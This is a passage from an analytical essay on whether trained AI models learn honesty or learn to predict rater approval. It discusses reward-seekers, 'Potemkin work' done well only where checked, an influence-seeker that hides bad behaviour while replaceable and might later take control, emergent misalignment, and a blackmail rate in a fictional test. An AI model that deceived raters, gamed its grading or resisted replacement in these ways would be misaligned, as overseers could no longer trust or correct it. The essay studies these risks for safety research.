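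- A bundle of habits: handle each task in the way that scored well on similar tasks in training, with no single aim behind the habits.

### Three cases

Suppose the trained coding assistant faces three requests and knows all the relevant facts. One is the 3,000-line billing change, where the tidy version contains a hidden double charge and the ugly version works.

In another, a user asks whether astronauts can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon with the naked eye. They can't, but the rater believes they can.

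The last request is for a fifty-line script that merges duplicate customer records. A careless script would sometimes merge the records of two people who share a name. A rater would easily notice this error, but the assistant knows that nobody will ever look at the script or its results.

| Rule | Double charge | Great Wall | Script nobody will check |
|---|---|---|---|
| This rater now | Tidy version | Yes | Careful |
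| This rater after an hour | Tidy version | No | Careful |
| A fully informed rater | Ugly version | No | Careful |
| The reward model | Probably tidy | Probably yes | Probably careful |
| Honesty with exceptions | Tidy if repeated payments are on the list, otherwise ugly | Yes if the misconception is on the list, otherwise no | Careful |
| Honesty where checking is possible | Probably tidy | No | Careless |
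| A bundle of habits | Probably tidy | Depends on the habit | Careful if it resembles training tasks |

With an extra half-hour, the rater can look up the answer and correct the misconception. The extra time hardly helps with the billing change, because at 200 lines an hour the rater reads only a fifteenth of the code. If the two passages that cause the double charge are in random places, the chance of reading both is about 1 in 225.

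The approval-predicting assistant writes the careful script even though nobody will grade it, because its rule depends on what raters would approve if they looked. Having no grader would change what it writes only if its rule also depended on whether somebody will look.

Some misconceptions are less clear-cut than the one about the Great Wall. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system that knows viruses cause flu but works for people who blame bad air, or "miasma". If ten guests catch flu at a party, the researchers think the system should say that miasma was present, because the word corresponds to a real pattern in how the illness occurs. If someone had poisoned the guests instead, that answer would be wrong. An honest model may therefore sometimes have to answer in terms of a mistaken theory.

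### Which rules would be safe to rely on

Only the rule of the fully informed rater gives the right result in all three cases, and "fully" has to mean more than "as well informed as people could become". Christiano and colleagues consider a reporter that reasons with the best picture of the world people and their AI assistants could develop on a limited computing budget. Like the improved simulator, this reporter would still miss a theft that relied on something people hadn't discovered. Such gaps could remain because training a model to explain why each protein folds as it does, for example, may take much more computation than training one to predict the folded shapes.

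But a model might not need to be right about everything. Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that honest answers to concrete questions, such as whether people are alive, fed and unharmed, would be enough. They sketch a procedure in which a person uses such answers to choose which possible version of themselves, a day from now, they would most trust to decide. That version chooses the next, and so on, until a much wiser successor judges what the AI system should do. Small mistakes could add up, though the researchers point out that people already run this risk whenever they make choices that shape who they become. If the procedure works, a model that tells the truth about plain facts and copies its raters on disputed questions could be safe.

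Honesty with exceptions would be nearly as useful as full honesty if the exceptions were few and the developers knew what they were. They could send every change involving repeated payments to a specialist and trust the assistant with the rest. But developers who knew about an error in the labels would probably have corrected it, so the remaining exceptions are likely to be ones they don't know about.

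The rule based on an hour of checking is safe when an hour is enough to judge the work. The reward model's scores are reliable only where it is accurate, and habits are reliable only on tasks close to those in training.

Being honest only where someone can check is the most deceptive of these rules, because every test of the assistant is itself a check. The assistant could pass every test and still do poor work where nobody can check. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) calls this "Potemkin work", after villages with showy fronts and nothing behind them. The paper is mainly about the risk of this in AI safety research, which is harder to check than research that makes AI more capable, because benchmark scores show whether a capabilities idea worked.

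Poor work in places that are hard to check doesn't prove that a model follows this rule. Redwood Research notes that the model may lack good methods for such work because it got no useful feedback on it, or may not try very hard.

### A list of exceptions or a model of the rater

An assistant can match a single kind of rater error by adding one exception to an otherwise honest rule. In the calculation with a thousand wrong labels, that exception saved as many bits as a complete model of the rater.

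Some invented figures show when the exceptions would stop being cheaper. In the earlier example of a language model that reuses what it already knows, honest translation took 200 extra bits and simulating the rater took 1,000. Suppose each exception takes another 100 bits, and raters make *k* kinds of systematic error:

honesty with exceptions = 200 + 100*k*

model of the rater = 1,000

The list is shorter than the model of the rater if there are fewer than eight kinds of error, and longer if there are more. If the network had to build its model of the rater from scratch, which would take 10,000 bits, the two would be equally long at 98 kinds. Gradient training doesn't compare totals this way, but the example shows why a few kinds of error, however often they recur, may leave most of a network's honesty intact.

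Anything that adds new kinds of error pushes training towards a model of the rater. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, an essay on the ARC report, reaches a similar conclusion informally. Its author expects a model trained on perfect data to learn "just figure out the answer", because predicting what people think adds a step. The more human biases show in the data, the more likely the model is to learn to predict people.

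Changing the raters can have the same effect. Suppose there are twenty raters, each with five blind spots of their own, and the assistant can tell who will judge its work. Honest translation with a hundred exceptions would take 10,200 bits. A general model of people would take 1,000 bits, plus 50 to describe each rater, for a total of 2,000. If the assistant can't tell the raters apart, changing them has the opposite effect. Each rater's private blind spots then look largely like noise, and the assistant can gain little by learning more than the errors the raters share.

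Training on diverse tasks also favors a model of the rater, because every task can strengthen that model, while an exception for repeated payments doesn't help with legal advice or essays.

Training may also stop partway, leaving a network that uses its model of the rater only for some topics. The Alignment Research Center considered a proposal to compress the predictor's internal state, keeping what the reporter needs to answer questions and discarding what would let it guess human beliefs. It expected the best compression to produce a reporter that translates directly in some places and imitates people in others. The report on eliciting latent knowledge suggests that a training method that favored honesty on perfect data would still produce it if the data had few enough errors, but gives no threshold.

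### Reporters that work out their own answers

A reporter can also give wrong answers to hard questions without copying anyone. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that the human simulator is only one of many reporters that work out answers themselves instead of reading them from the predictor. These reporters might reason much as people do or use quite different concepts, and still answer every training question correctly. They may be trying to find the truth rather than to please people, and fail on harder questions because they never learned how to answer them.

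This distinguishes what a model aims at from the information it can use in pursuing that aim. An assistant that aims to find faults, but can't use what the rest of the network represents about the double charge, will deliver the tidy version. It may still get the Great Wall right and write the careful script. A tool that finds the double charge would help this assistant immediately, because finding faults is already its aim. An approval-predicting assistant would use the tool's report only if raters would see the fault too.

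The essay concludes that such reporters won't get far beyond the questions people can answer, though it allows some progress in a few areas. That seems too strong as a general claim. Someone who learns to add three-digit numbers can add thirty-digit ones by repeating the same steps. An assistant that learned to trace a payment through fifty lines might likewise trace one through 3,000, given enough time. The claim is more convincing where the answer depends on facts the reporter has never learned, such as the behavior of transistors that no person understands.

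### Fitness-seekers after oversight ends

Several of these rules could come from a model that understands its training and pursues something close to its score. In Redwood Research's account of fitness-seekers, Mallen argues that such a model need not pursue reward, and describes three idealized types.

A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants the highest reward for the current episode, meaning all the actions that share a reward. A return-on-the-action seeker cares only about how strongly training will reinforce its present action. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, this depends on the return:

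*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + *γr*ₜ₊₁ + *γ*²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and *γ* is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. If the only reward comes at the end of an episode, as is standard for language models, this model behaves like the reward-on-the-episode seeker. If different actions earn different rewards, it may neglect the rest of the job to improve its own return. A deployment influence-seeker's goal is to be the model used after training, and it will give up reward to achieve that.

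During training, all three would normally deliver the tidy billing change and agree with the rater about the Great Wall. They could still expose one another's faults. If a reward-on-the-episode seeker reviews a program that another copy of itself wrote, and is rewarded separately for the review, it should report the double charge, since it gains nothing from protecting the other copy. Mallen expects such reports to stop once faults become too subtle for developers to confirm even by careful inspection, because the reviewer would then expect no reward for reporting them.

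The two reward-focused types are harder to predict once nobody is grading them, since the reward they pursue may no longer exist. Mallen thinks their behavior depends on whether a model "conditions" on being in training. A conditioning model acts as if it were in training, however strong the evidence against it, so it would probably write the careful script. A non-conditioning model gives reward less weight as it becomes surer that training is over. If it sees a 5% chance that it is still in training, it gives reward a twentieth of its full weight, and whether the script is careful depends mostly on its other motives.

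Training gives conditioning models some advantage, because other models may put in less effort when they wrongly believe nobody is grading them. The advantage could be small if models are never as confident that they are ungraded during training as they are in deployment. A model with no reward to pursue may also reflect on its motives and change them. Redwood Research adds that if even one copy adopts an ambitious goal, it might pass it to others through shared notes or memory.

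Even after grading ends, an influence-seeker would keep behaving well wherever someone might discover bad behavior, as long as developers can still replace it. Unlike a reward-seeker, it would turn down an honest offer to set its own reward to the maximum. Developers who train away visible reward-seeking may therefore end up with an influence-seeker they can't detect. If it becomes powerful enough to stop anyone from replacing it, it no longer has a reason to cooperate, and Mallen thinks it might then take control.

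Mallen stresses that these types are idealized and expects real models to have mixed motives. One of his examples is a model that sees itself as a helpful assistant but has learned from training that users want whatever earns reward. Like a reward-seeker, it would deliver the tidy billing change. But it might switch if convinced that the customer would prefer the ugly version that works, whereas a pure reward-seeker would switch only if it expected the ugly version to score better.

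## Whether a text-trained model's idea of goodness is a model of human judgment

A model that tracks goodness needs a concept of goodness. A language model learns that concept from text in which people have recorded their own judgments of what is good. If the concept is only a summary of those judgments, a model that tracks goodness is still predicting approval, but from a much larger group than its raters.

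That would bring the two rules closer together, but they would still differ. Suppose the coding assistant's concept of a bad program is "a program that people call bad". Almost everyone who knows that a program charges customers twice calls it bad. An assistant that applies this concept to what it knows about the billing change, rather than to what a rater could learn in half an hour, delivers the ugly version that works.

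The origin of the model's concept of goodness matters more when people know the facts and still judge badly. Suppose a user asks for a page where customers can cancel a subscription, and raters prefer a version that makes customers click through six screens of offers. The raters see all six screens and approve because every company they have worked for does the same. The kind of concept the assistant has learned determines whether it could ever disagree with them.

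### A summary of human verdicts

The simplest possibility is that the model's concept of goodness reproduces human judgments, including mistaken ones. If most writers of a period condemned a practice, a model trained to predict their text will be most accurate if it predicts condemnation, whether or not the practice was wrong.

Models trained only on old text behave roughly as this account predicts. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. When prompted with a phrase from the period meaning "The Jewish question in Galicia", one of them wrote about a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, a hostile stereotype of the time. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) reports that a model of classical Chinese reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy.

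But the Polish prompt named the topic, and a neutral news opening produced a birth notice instead. These samples show that a model can reproduce its sources' prejudices, but not that it lacks another standard by which those prejudices are mistaken.

### A pattern that can correct the verdicts

A model trained on a million sums, some of them wrong, may predict them best by learning to add. If the mistakes are scattered, the rule "add the numbers and expect an occasional mistake" predicts the text about as well as any rule can, and it also identifies the mistakes. A model might learn a concept of goodness in the same way. A few considerations, such as harm, fairness and consent, could explain most of the moral verdicts in its training text, and a verdict that didn't fit them would look like a mistake.

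Outside morality, models sometimes outperform their sources. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on records of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the data. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, studied how this can happen by training a model on the writing of simulated experts, who described a large set of invented facts and each made different mistakes. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. On a typical fact, about twenty experts agree on the right answer while the other eighty give many different wrong ones, so the most common answer is usually right.

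This doesn't work if everyone makes the same mistake. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured how much probability the model gave to the correct solution:

share = P(correct) ÷ (P(correct) + total P of all possible wrong solutions)

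A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, but smaller ones showed no preference for correct solutions. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, no model from 3.5 to 86 million parameters scored above 48.8%. These scores fell below 50% because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. With a false rule constructed differently, a model with 86 million parameters scored 55.6%, so models can sometimes favor correct solutions even when the errors are consistent. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this exception.

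These models are tiny, and half of their solutions were wrong. Still, the prejudices of an era resemble the consistent false rule more than random slips, and a majority vote among writers who share a prejudice will confirm it. Abreu and colleagues describe another way a model can exceed its sources, by combining facts that no single expert knew all of. The equivalent in ethics would be combining principles and facts that people accept separately to reach a conclusion few of them have drawn.

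### Many concepts, with one selected by context

Perhaps a model has several concepts of goodness. Its training text includes writing by bishops, utilitarian philosophers and anonymous people arguing online, and to predict them all, it needs some idea of what each would call good. The prompt or later training would then determine which concept the model uses.

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) offers some evidence for this in the case of truth. The researchers trained models on made-up arithmetic from simulated agents. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's internal activations as input, to predict whether an answer would be truthful. The probe did better when the truthful agents formed a recognizable group. The models seem to have represented truthfulness partly as a property of a kind of writer.

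If this account is right, human feedback mostly selects a character for the coding assistant. A conscientious engineer and an engineer who only wants to pass review both appear in the training text, and both write good fifty-line programs. Correct ratings of those programs can't distinguish the two, so the question becomes which character training selects. Each character's concept of goodness could also be either a summary of human verdicts or a pattern that can be used to correct them.

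### Wentworth's argument

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that a model might learn human values from prediction alone and that later feedback might then make it pursue them. He starts with the difficulty that a perfect simulation of people would contain their values without identifying them. In the same way, a simulation of every molecule in a forest contains all the information about the trees but doesn't show which molecules make up a tree.

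Neural networks learn simple representations of trees, sometimes in a single neuron. Wentworth explains this by calling "tree" a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps the information that matters at a distance and discards the rest, such as the exact position of each cell. Any system with limited capacity needs such summaries, so different systems tend to learn the same ones. He put the chance that networks trained for prediction would also learn a simple representation of human values at about 70%.

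The next step in Wentworth's argument, training on feedback, relies on the feedback being bad. If the ratings are so noisy that they fit human values as well as they fit the process that produced them, a model that already represents human values can score well by using that representation, and may never learn to model the raters. The data must be good enough to indicate human values but too noisy to reveal how the raters work, and Wentworth warned that there may be no level of noise that meets both conditions. He gave this route a 10–20% chance if the representation exists, and put the whole path at about 10%. In the earlier example with a thousand wrong labels, an ideal learner would have had thousands of bits of evidence about the raters' mistakes, which suggests that a learner that uses its data well would soon have enough evidence to model the raters.

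One reviewer objected that "human values" has two meanings. It could mean what an ideal philosopher would conclude after long reflection, but the reviewer wouldn't recognize that even from ten examples, and so doubted that it was a natural category. Or it could mean whatever people mean by the phrase, which any good language model learns, but which is full of contradictions. The reviewer expected that an AI maximizing "human values" in the sense used in the average YouTube video would produce displays of virtue and do little good.

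Another reviewer accepted a weaker version of the argument. A model that already has useful concepts needs fewer labels to learn human values, but it still needs some, and developers can be wrong about how the labels relate to the values.

Wentworth replied that he was confident only about the inputs to human values, the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people. He was much less sure about the values themselves, which vary more between cultures than the idea of a tree does. In the notation used for the robot hand, natural abstractions might give the model the features *t* that people care about, but not the weights *w*. Having the right features is enough for the double charge, where everyone agrees on the weights, but not for the cancellation page.

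### Facts, values and ideal judges

A false belief about the world tends to produce surprises. If every engineer wrongly believes the billing change works, customers will still complain about paying twice, some of them in writing. Knowing the truth would help a model predict those complaints, whatever the engineers wrote. Moral beliefs face no comparable check. Customers may complain about the six screens too, but the company can accept every fact in their complaints and still think the page is fair. Arguments and the need for consistency can push people to revise their moral views, but a text-trained model learns about this only through what people have written.

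In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad think humanity's moral record gives little reason to expect that aligning AI with human preferences would prevent catastrophe rather than cause it. They argue that anyone working on alignment must address evolutionary debunking arguments, which hold that natural selection shaped some of our values in a way that undermines them. For instance, people may favor their own group because doing so helped their ancestors survive, whether or not it is right. If such an argument succeeds, almost every writer makes the same error.

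Some philosophers hold that goodness does depend on judgment, but on the judgment of suitable people under suitable conditions. In ideal observer theory, an act is good if a fully informed, impartial and consistent judge would approve of it. A model of human judgment could then be exactly what tracking goodness requires, provided it models the right judge. The gap between this judge and an actual rater has two parts. If *v* stands for the weights the ideal judge would use and Σ means adding over all the features, then:

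ideal approval − rating = Σ *w*(*t* − *b*) + Σ (*v* − *w*)*t*

The first sum is the effect of the rater's mistaken beliefs. The second is the effect of the values the rater would change if they became impartial and consistent. The first sum is large for the double charge and zero for the cancellation page, where the rater has seen everything, but the second sum may still be nonzero for the cancellation page.

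The definition of goodness used so far, what raters would want if they saw everything relevant, removes only the first sum. A model might estimate the second sum from the many written accounts of people changing their minds. But choosing which conditions make a judge ideal is itself a value judgment, and different choices could give different weights.

### Probes for truth and probes for belief

Researchers can partly test whether a model represents truth separately from what people believe. They usually train a probe on the activations that true and false statements produce. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) cautions that the probe might respond to how many people believe a statement, or to whether a person mentioned in the text would believe it. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) suggests that probes may instead capture the model's own belief, which can be wrong.

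Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, separated some of these possibilities by using claims that people once believed but are now known to be false. They chose fifteen historical characters, ten real people and five typical figures of an era. For each character, they wrote 120 false claims the character would have accepted and 120 false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected. One of the claims Charles Darwin would have accepted was that the "luminiferous aether" carries light waves.

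In the language model Llama 3.3 70B, researchers found one direction in the activations that separated true statements from false ones, and another that separated what a character would accept from what the character would reject. The two directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.003, where 1 would mean they were the same. The model therefore seems to represent "people of that time believed this" separately from "this is true", which is hard to explain if its idea of truth is just an average of what people have written.

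But the labels for "true" come from what people accept today, so the probe can't separate truth from the modern consensus. Sturgeon and colleagues add that the probe may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is. A comparable probe for goodness would need bad acts that almost everyone approves of, and someone who could label them as bad.

### When narrow bad training spreads

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior also behaves badly on unrelated tasks. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) credits the finding to Betley and colleagues, who used data such as insecure code. The paper also reports that training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

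The effect also extends to what a model treats as true. Sturgeon and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice and probed them with statements about other subjects. They scored the statements on a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1. In Llama, scores for false statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people responsible rose by 0.28, while scores for neutral falsehoods barely changed. Training a different model on insecure code produced the same pattern.

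An obvious explanation is that the network has a general feature for good and bad, and that training on bad medical advice shifts it. If the network stored each kind of wrongdoing separately, this training should teach it only to give bad medical advice. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the damage varies between questions, so the feature can't be perfectly general. They could partly predict the variation from how the model represented each question before the narrow training, which suggests that the damage follows associations the model already had.

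Researchers disagree about how deeply this training changes a model, though their results are compatible. *Activation Steering* took a direction for honesty from the original model, added it to the misaligned one, and roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers. It concludes that the honesty direction hadn't rotated. Sturgeon and colleagues found that the truth direction had rotated, with a cosine of about 0.58 between the old and new directions. The two results concern different directions and different training data. Also, at that angle, adding the old direction would still have more than half its effect along the new one.

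Emergent misalignment is good evidence that models connect many kinds of wrongdoing, but weak evidence about what connects them. Almost every writer condemns both dangerous medical advice and the denial of atrocities. Training a model to give dangerous medical advice would therefore make it more likely to deny atrocities whether the training strengthened a feature for badness itself, strengthened a feature for "what people call bad," or shifted the model to a villainous character.

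### What a trained character believes

Sturgeon and colleagues also tested whether a model that takes on a character adopts the character's beliefs. They finetuned the model in the ordinary way on 300 answers in the voice of a character such as Darwin. They compared this with a more thorough method called Open Character Training, in which developers write a short description of the character's worldview, train the model to prefer answers that fit it, and then train the model on the character's descriptions of itself.

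The researchers presented a false claim as the model's own and challenged the claim by saying that many experts disagree. They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B, with the model trained on bad medical advice for comparison.

| Training | Shift of false claims towards "true" | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
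| Ordinary finetuning on a character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The claims in the first two rows are ones the characters would have believed. The shift in the last row is for falsehoods about historical atrocities, while the other figures cover a wider range of topics.

After ordinary finetuning, the model identified itself as the character 98% of the time but mostly gave up the character's false beliefs when challenged. A character can evidently change what a model writes without greatly changing what it represents as true. Open Character Training had a stronger effect, and the model denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than before. The effects were weaker in a smaller model, Qwen 3 8B.

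A model may therefore keep the same picture of the facts whichever character is selected, at least until training goes deep enough to alter it. The experiment tests claims about facts, so it doesn't show whether a model also keeps the same picture of goodness when it plays a bishop or a furrier.

### A conclusion that most writers rejected

A better test would use a moral view that most writers of the training text rejected, even though they accepted premises that lead to it. The model should label the view wrong if its concept of goodness summarizes the writers' verdicts, but might label it right if the concept explains them.

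In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on historical English text, to judge twelve contested matters, including contraception and interracial marriage. The models took opposite sides on ten, as one would expect if models absorb the verdicts of their time. But the researchers chose contested questions, and they had to force GPT-5.5 to take sides because it often declined. Each model also gave a short reason for its verdict, but all twelve questions were about particular practices, not the general principles behind them. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether talkie accepted premises that contradicted its verdicts.

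talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* collection makes a fairer comparison possible. It includes the older model, whose training text dates from before 1931, and a modern twin with the same architecture and the same amount of training computation. Treatment of animals would be a suitable subject, since *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals, and the environment* (Leach, 2023) reports that written concern for them has grown. Researchers might use these premises:

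- It is wrong to cause an animal great pain for a trivial benefit.
- Steel traps cause animals great pain.
- Looking fashionable is a trivial benefit.

Together the premises imply that catching animals in steel traps for fashionable coats is wrong. The researchers would first check that most writers of the period accepted each premise and rejected the conclusion. They would then remove texts that argue for the conclusion and train a new model on the rest, so that it couldn't just repeat a reformer's argument.

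Next, they would train a probe on acts that the writers praised or condemned, leaving out acts involving animals, and apply it to fur trapping. If the concept summarizes verdicts, the probe should rate trapping about as favorably as the writers did. If the model can use the concept to correct those verdicts, the probe should rate trapping less favorably than they did, even when no premises appear in the prompt. If the model has many concepts, the rating should depend on whether the prompt suggests that a reformer or a furrier is writing.

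A low rating for fur trapping still wouldn't prove that the model tracks goodness. People who notice that their beliefs conflict can give up a premise instead of accepting the conclusion, and a model might likewise give animal pain less weight than the writers did. The researchers would also need to test arguments that lead from accepted premises to conclusions that seem monstrous today, because a model that accepts those as well is only following arguments. And they would be using the moral views of 2026 to decide which conclusions count as corrections.

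## Whether the order of learning decides the outcome

Even if a language model has a concept of goodness that can correct its sources, the model may not act on that concept. It also has a concept of what raters approve, and feedback could train it to act on either one. Some researchers hope that the order of learning favors goodness. The coding assistant might learn to write working programs and mention the faults it notices before it can tell what a rater would overlook. Because these habits already score well, later training would keep them even after the assistant could predict its raters.

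The opposing hypothesis is that the habits last only until the assistant can predict its raters, after which training replaces them wherever acting on those predictions scores higher.

### High and low path dependence

In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger described two ways training might work. If path dependence is high, training runs can produce very different models depending on what each model learned along the way. If it is low, similar runs converge on essentially the same simple solution, whatever happened early on.

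Hubinger cited evidence for both high and low path dependence. Researchers who repeatedly finetuned the language model BERT on the same data got models that sometimes generalized very differently, which suggests high path dependence. His evidence for low path dependence was "grokking", where a network trained on arithmetic seems to learn nothing general for a long time and then settles on exactly the right algorithm. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence but considered both possible.

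In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022), Vivek Hebbar and Hubinger suggest how each could come about. A feature learned early may work well enough that nothing pushes the network to build an alternative. Or a more general circuit (a group of connected parts that performs some computation) may form late in training and replace the cruder early ones. They add that whether a model keeps what it learned early is a separate question from whether different runs end up alike. For example, every run could keep what it learned early, and the runs could still end up alike because they all learned the same things first.

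The training path may also affect how a network encodes features more than which features it learns. *Same features, different encodings* (2025) compared grokking with steady learning on three small tasks, including modular addition and a standard image-recognition task, and found that networks learned the same features both ways but encoded them differently.

If path dependence is low, the rule the coding assistant learns first doesn't affect which rule it ends up with. That depends on the length and speed of the rules, the machinery they can reuse, and the raters' errors. Finding that the assistant is honest halfway through training is therefore only weak evidence that the finished one will be.

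If path dependence is high and every rating is correct, the rule an assistant learns first should persist, because the other rule never scores higher. An assistant that first learned to predict approval would therefore keep doing so however many correct ratings it received. If raters make systematic errors, predicting approval scores higher on some tasks, so an assistant that first learned to track goodness would keep doing so only if small updates don't lead from that rule to the other.

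### Why a perfect score protects a habit

Suppose the assistant decides what to write by asking what the rater would approve with probability *p*, and otherwise by asking what would work. Call the average rewards for these two approaches *r*ₐ and *r*₉. Then:

average reward = *p* × *r*ₐ + (1 − *p*) × *r*₉

A network typically sets such a probability through an internal score *z*, with *p* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). The average gradient update then changes *z* in proportion to:

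*p*(1 − *p*)(*r*ₐ − *r*₉)

If asking what would work already earns full reward, *r*ₐ can't be higher, so the average update either strengthens the honest habit or leaves it unchanged. This protection is incomplete because individual updates are noisy and updates for other tasks can change parameters the habit relies on.

Now suppose that in 2% of tasks the rater overlooks a fault, and predicting the rater earns 0.5 more reward there. If the same *z* governs every task, the average push is 0.02 × 0.5 × *p*(1 − *p*). This is tiny, but it always points the same way, and the other 98% of tasks don't oppose it because both approaches earn the same reward on them. If *p* starts at a small value *p*₀, the number of updates it takes to reach one half is roughly:

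1 ÷ (learning rate × 0.01 × *p*₀)

Halving the share of misjudged tasks therefore doubles the time it takes to lose the honest habit, but the habit is still lost unless training stops first. If the assistant can recognize the misjudged 2% of tasks, it may have a separate *z* for them. It would then learn to predict the rater only on those tasks, which is the rule called honesty with exceptions above.

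### Why the hopeful order is unlikely

Hubinger makes the same argument in terms of proxies, the rough goals and habits a model picks up early. If the proxies become perfect before the model understands how it is trained, no change can improve its score, so training leaves it as it is. He thinks this order is very unlikely when the goal is complex. Refining the proxies and refining the model's understanding of the world both bring diminishing returns, so gradient descent should improve them together. On hard tasks, he expects most of the early gains to come from understanding the world.

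The model's picture of the world would then contain more information about what training rewards than its proxies do. Updates could build a circuit that retrieves the training objective from that picture and directs the model's behavior toward it. As the circuit outperformed the old proxies, they would gradually lose their influence. Updates could also turn the proxies into long-term goals, which would give the model a schemer's reason to score well.

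The new circuit has to look up something specific, such as what a certain person says or what the head of the company wants. Hubinger assumes that training eventually includes cases that expose every wrong choice of what to look up. But raters with predictable blind spots don't provide such cases for the faults they miss, and they give the highest scores to a circuit that looks up their verdict.

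Pretraining has made it even harder to defend the hopeful order, in which the assistant acquires honest habits before it learns about raters and reward models. In 2022, Hubinger thought that language models knew a lot about machine learning but not that they were being trained. A language model now reads about raters and reward models before it receives any feedback, so the assistant doesn't acquire honest habits first.

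But knowing about raters is different from thinking about them while choosing what to write. "Goodness first" can still mean that the honest approach guides behavior first, so *p*₀ is small when feedback training begins. If Turner is right that updates strengthen only what led to reward, this order matters a great deal. In the formula above, if reading about raters raised *p*₀ from one in a million to one in a thousand, the honest habit would disappear about a thousand times sooner. A small starting value can still grow, and OpenAI's o3 model did follow its grader more as its reinforcement learning went on.

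### A toy model of when reward-seeking emerges

Thinking about the grader can raise an assistant's score even if the grader never makes a mistake. An assistant that is still a mediocre programmer, for example, may score better if it works out what the tests are likely to check. This advantage shrinks as the assistant gets better at programming, so the outcome may depend on whether the tendency to think about the grader becomes common before the advantage disappears.

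Suppose there are *N* kinds of task, and each round of training includes one update on each kind. Thinking about the grader initially earns *g* more reward, and this advantage shrinks by a small fraction *k* every round. The tendency to think about the grader carries over fully from one kind of task to another, while programming skill doesn't carry over at all. With the learning rate set to 1, adding up the shrinking pushes shows that *p* reaches one half only if *N* is greater than roughly:

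*k* ÷ (*g* × *p*₀)

If *g* is 0.2 and *k* is 2%, this takes about 100 kinds of task when *p*₀ is one in a thousand, and about ten when *p*₀ is one in a hundred. So reward-seeking is more likely when training is diverse, and when the model is already inclined to think about its grader.

These figures are invented, and the conclusion about diversity depends on which skills carry over between kinds of task. If programming skill carried over as well as thinking about the grader does, *k* would grow in proportion to *N* and the number of kinds of task would make no difference. Systematic rater errors also change the result. They keep the advantage from ever shrinking to zero, so *p* keeps rising even with one kind of task, and diversity affects only how fast it rises.

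The toy model also treats thinking about the grader as a single tendency that is either present or absent, but real reasoning is probably less clear-cut. Researchers could test the formula in small model organisms by setting the starting tendency, the advantage and the amount of carry-over, then checking whether training follows it.

### Putting documents before feedback

If feedback training starts too late for goodness to come first, developers could try to instil it earlier. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) proposes designing the training data around chosen values from the first token, and warns that post-training may begin too late for robust alignment. The paper doesn't test this proposal, but researchers have since tested a related method called alignment midtraining. They train a pretrained model further on documents that describe how an AI system should behave, before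 it learns to chat or receives any reward.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some of the models, about 1% of the training text was invented documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations. These models chose a bad action over a good one 9% of the time, compared with 45% for models trained without the documents. The researchers then finetuned all the models in the same way, on conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. After finetuning, when the prompt asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the rates were 9% with the documents and 34% without them.

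However, values learned early didn't always persist. Another model was trained on documents about AI systems behaving badly, and after the same finetuning it chose bad actions less often than the model with no added documents.

Tice and colleagues also varied when the models saw the good documents. Before finetuning, the effect was larger when the documents came late, which suggests that recent training mattered more than early training. After finetuning, models that had seen the documents throughout pretraining chose the bad action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for models that had seen them only in the last 1%. The first group had seen about ten times as many documents, so the difference could be due to quantity, timing or both. The experiment also didn't include the reinforcement learning used to improve models' reasoning.

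OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) added that stage. The researchers trained three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One copy was trained on about 340 million tokens of the good documents, one on the same amount of the bad ones, and one on neither. Each copy then learned mathematics and coding through finetuning and reinforcement learning, with no safety training. On questions close to the documents, the three copies still ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than in the earlier study. In most tests of ordinary conversation, the copies trained on good and bad documents scored similarly. In tests where the model acted on its own, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

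Anthropic had more success in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Training on documents about the principles the company wants its model Claude to follow, along with stories about admirable AI systems, reduced how often a model blackmailed someone in a fictional test from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefit of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

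But that reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, which was consistent with the documents, and the formula above predicts that a habit will survive when no other behavior scores higher. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit its reward in tasks that encourage such exploitation.

### When later training disagrees

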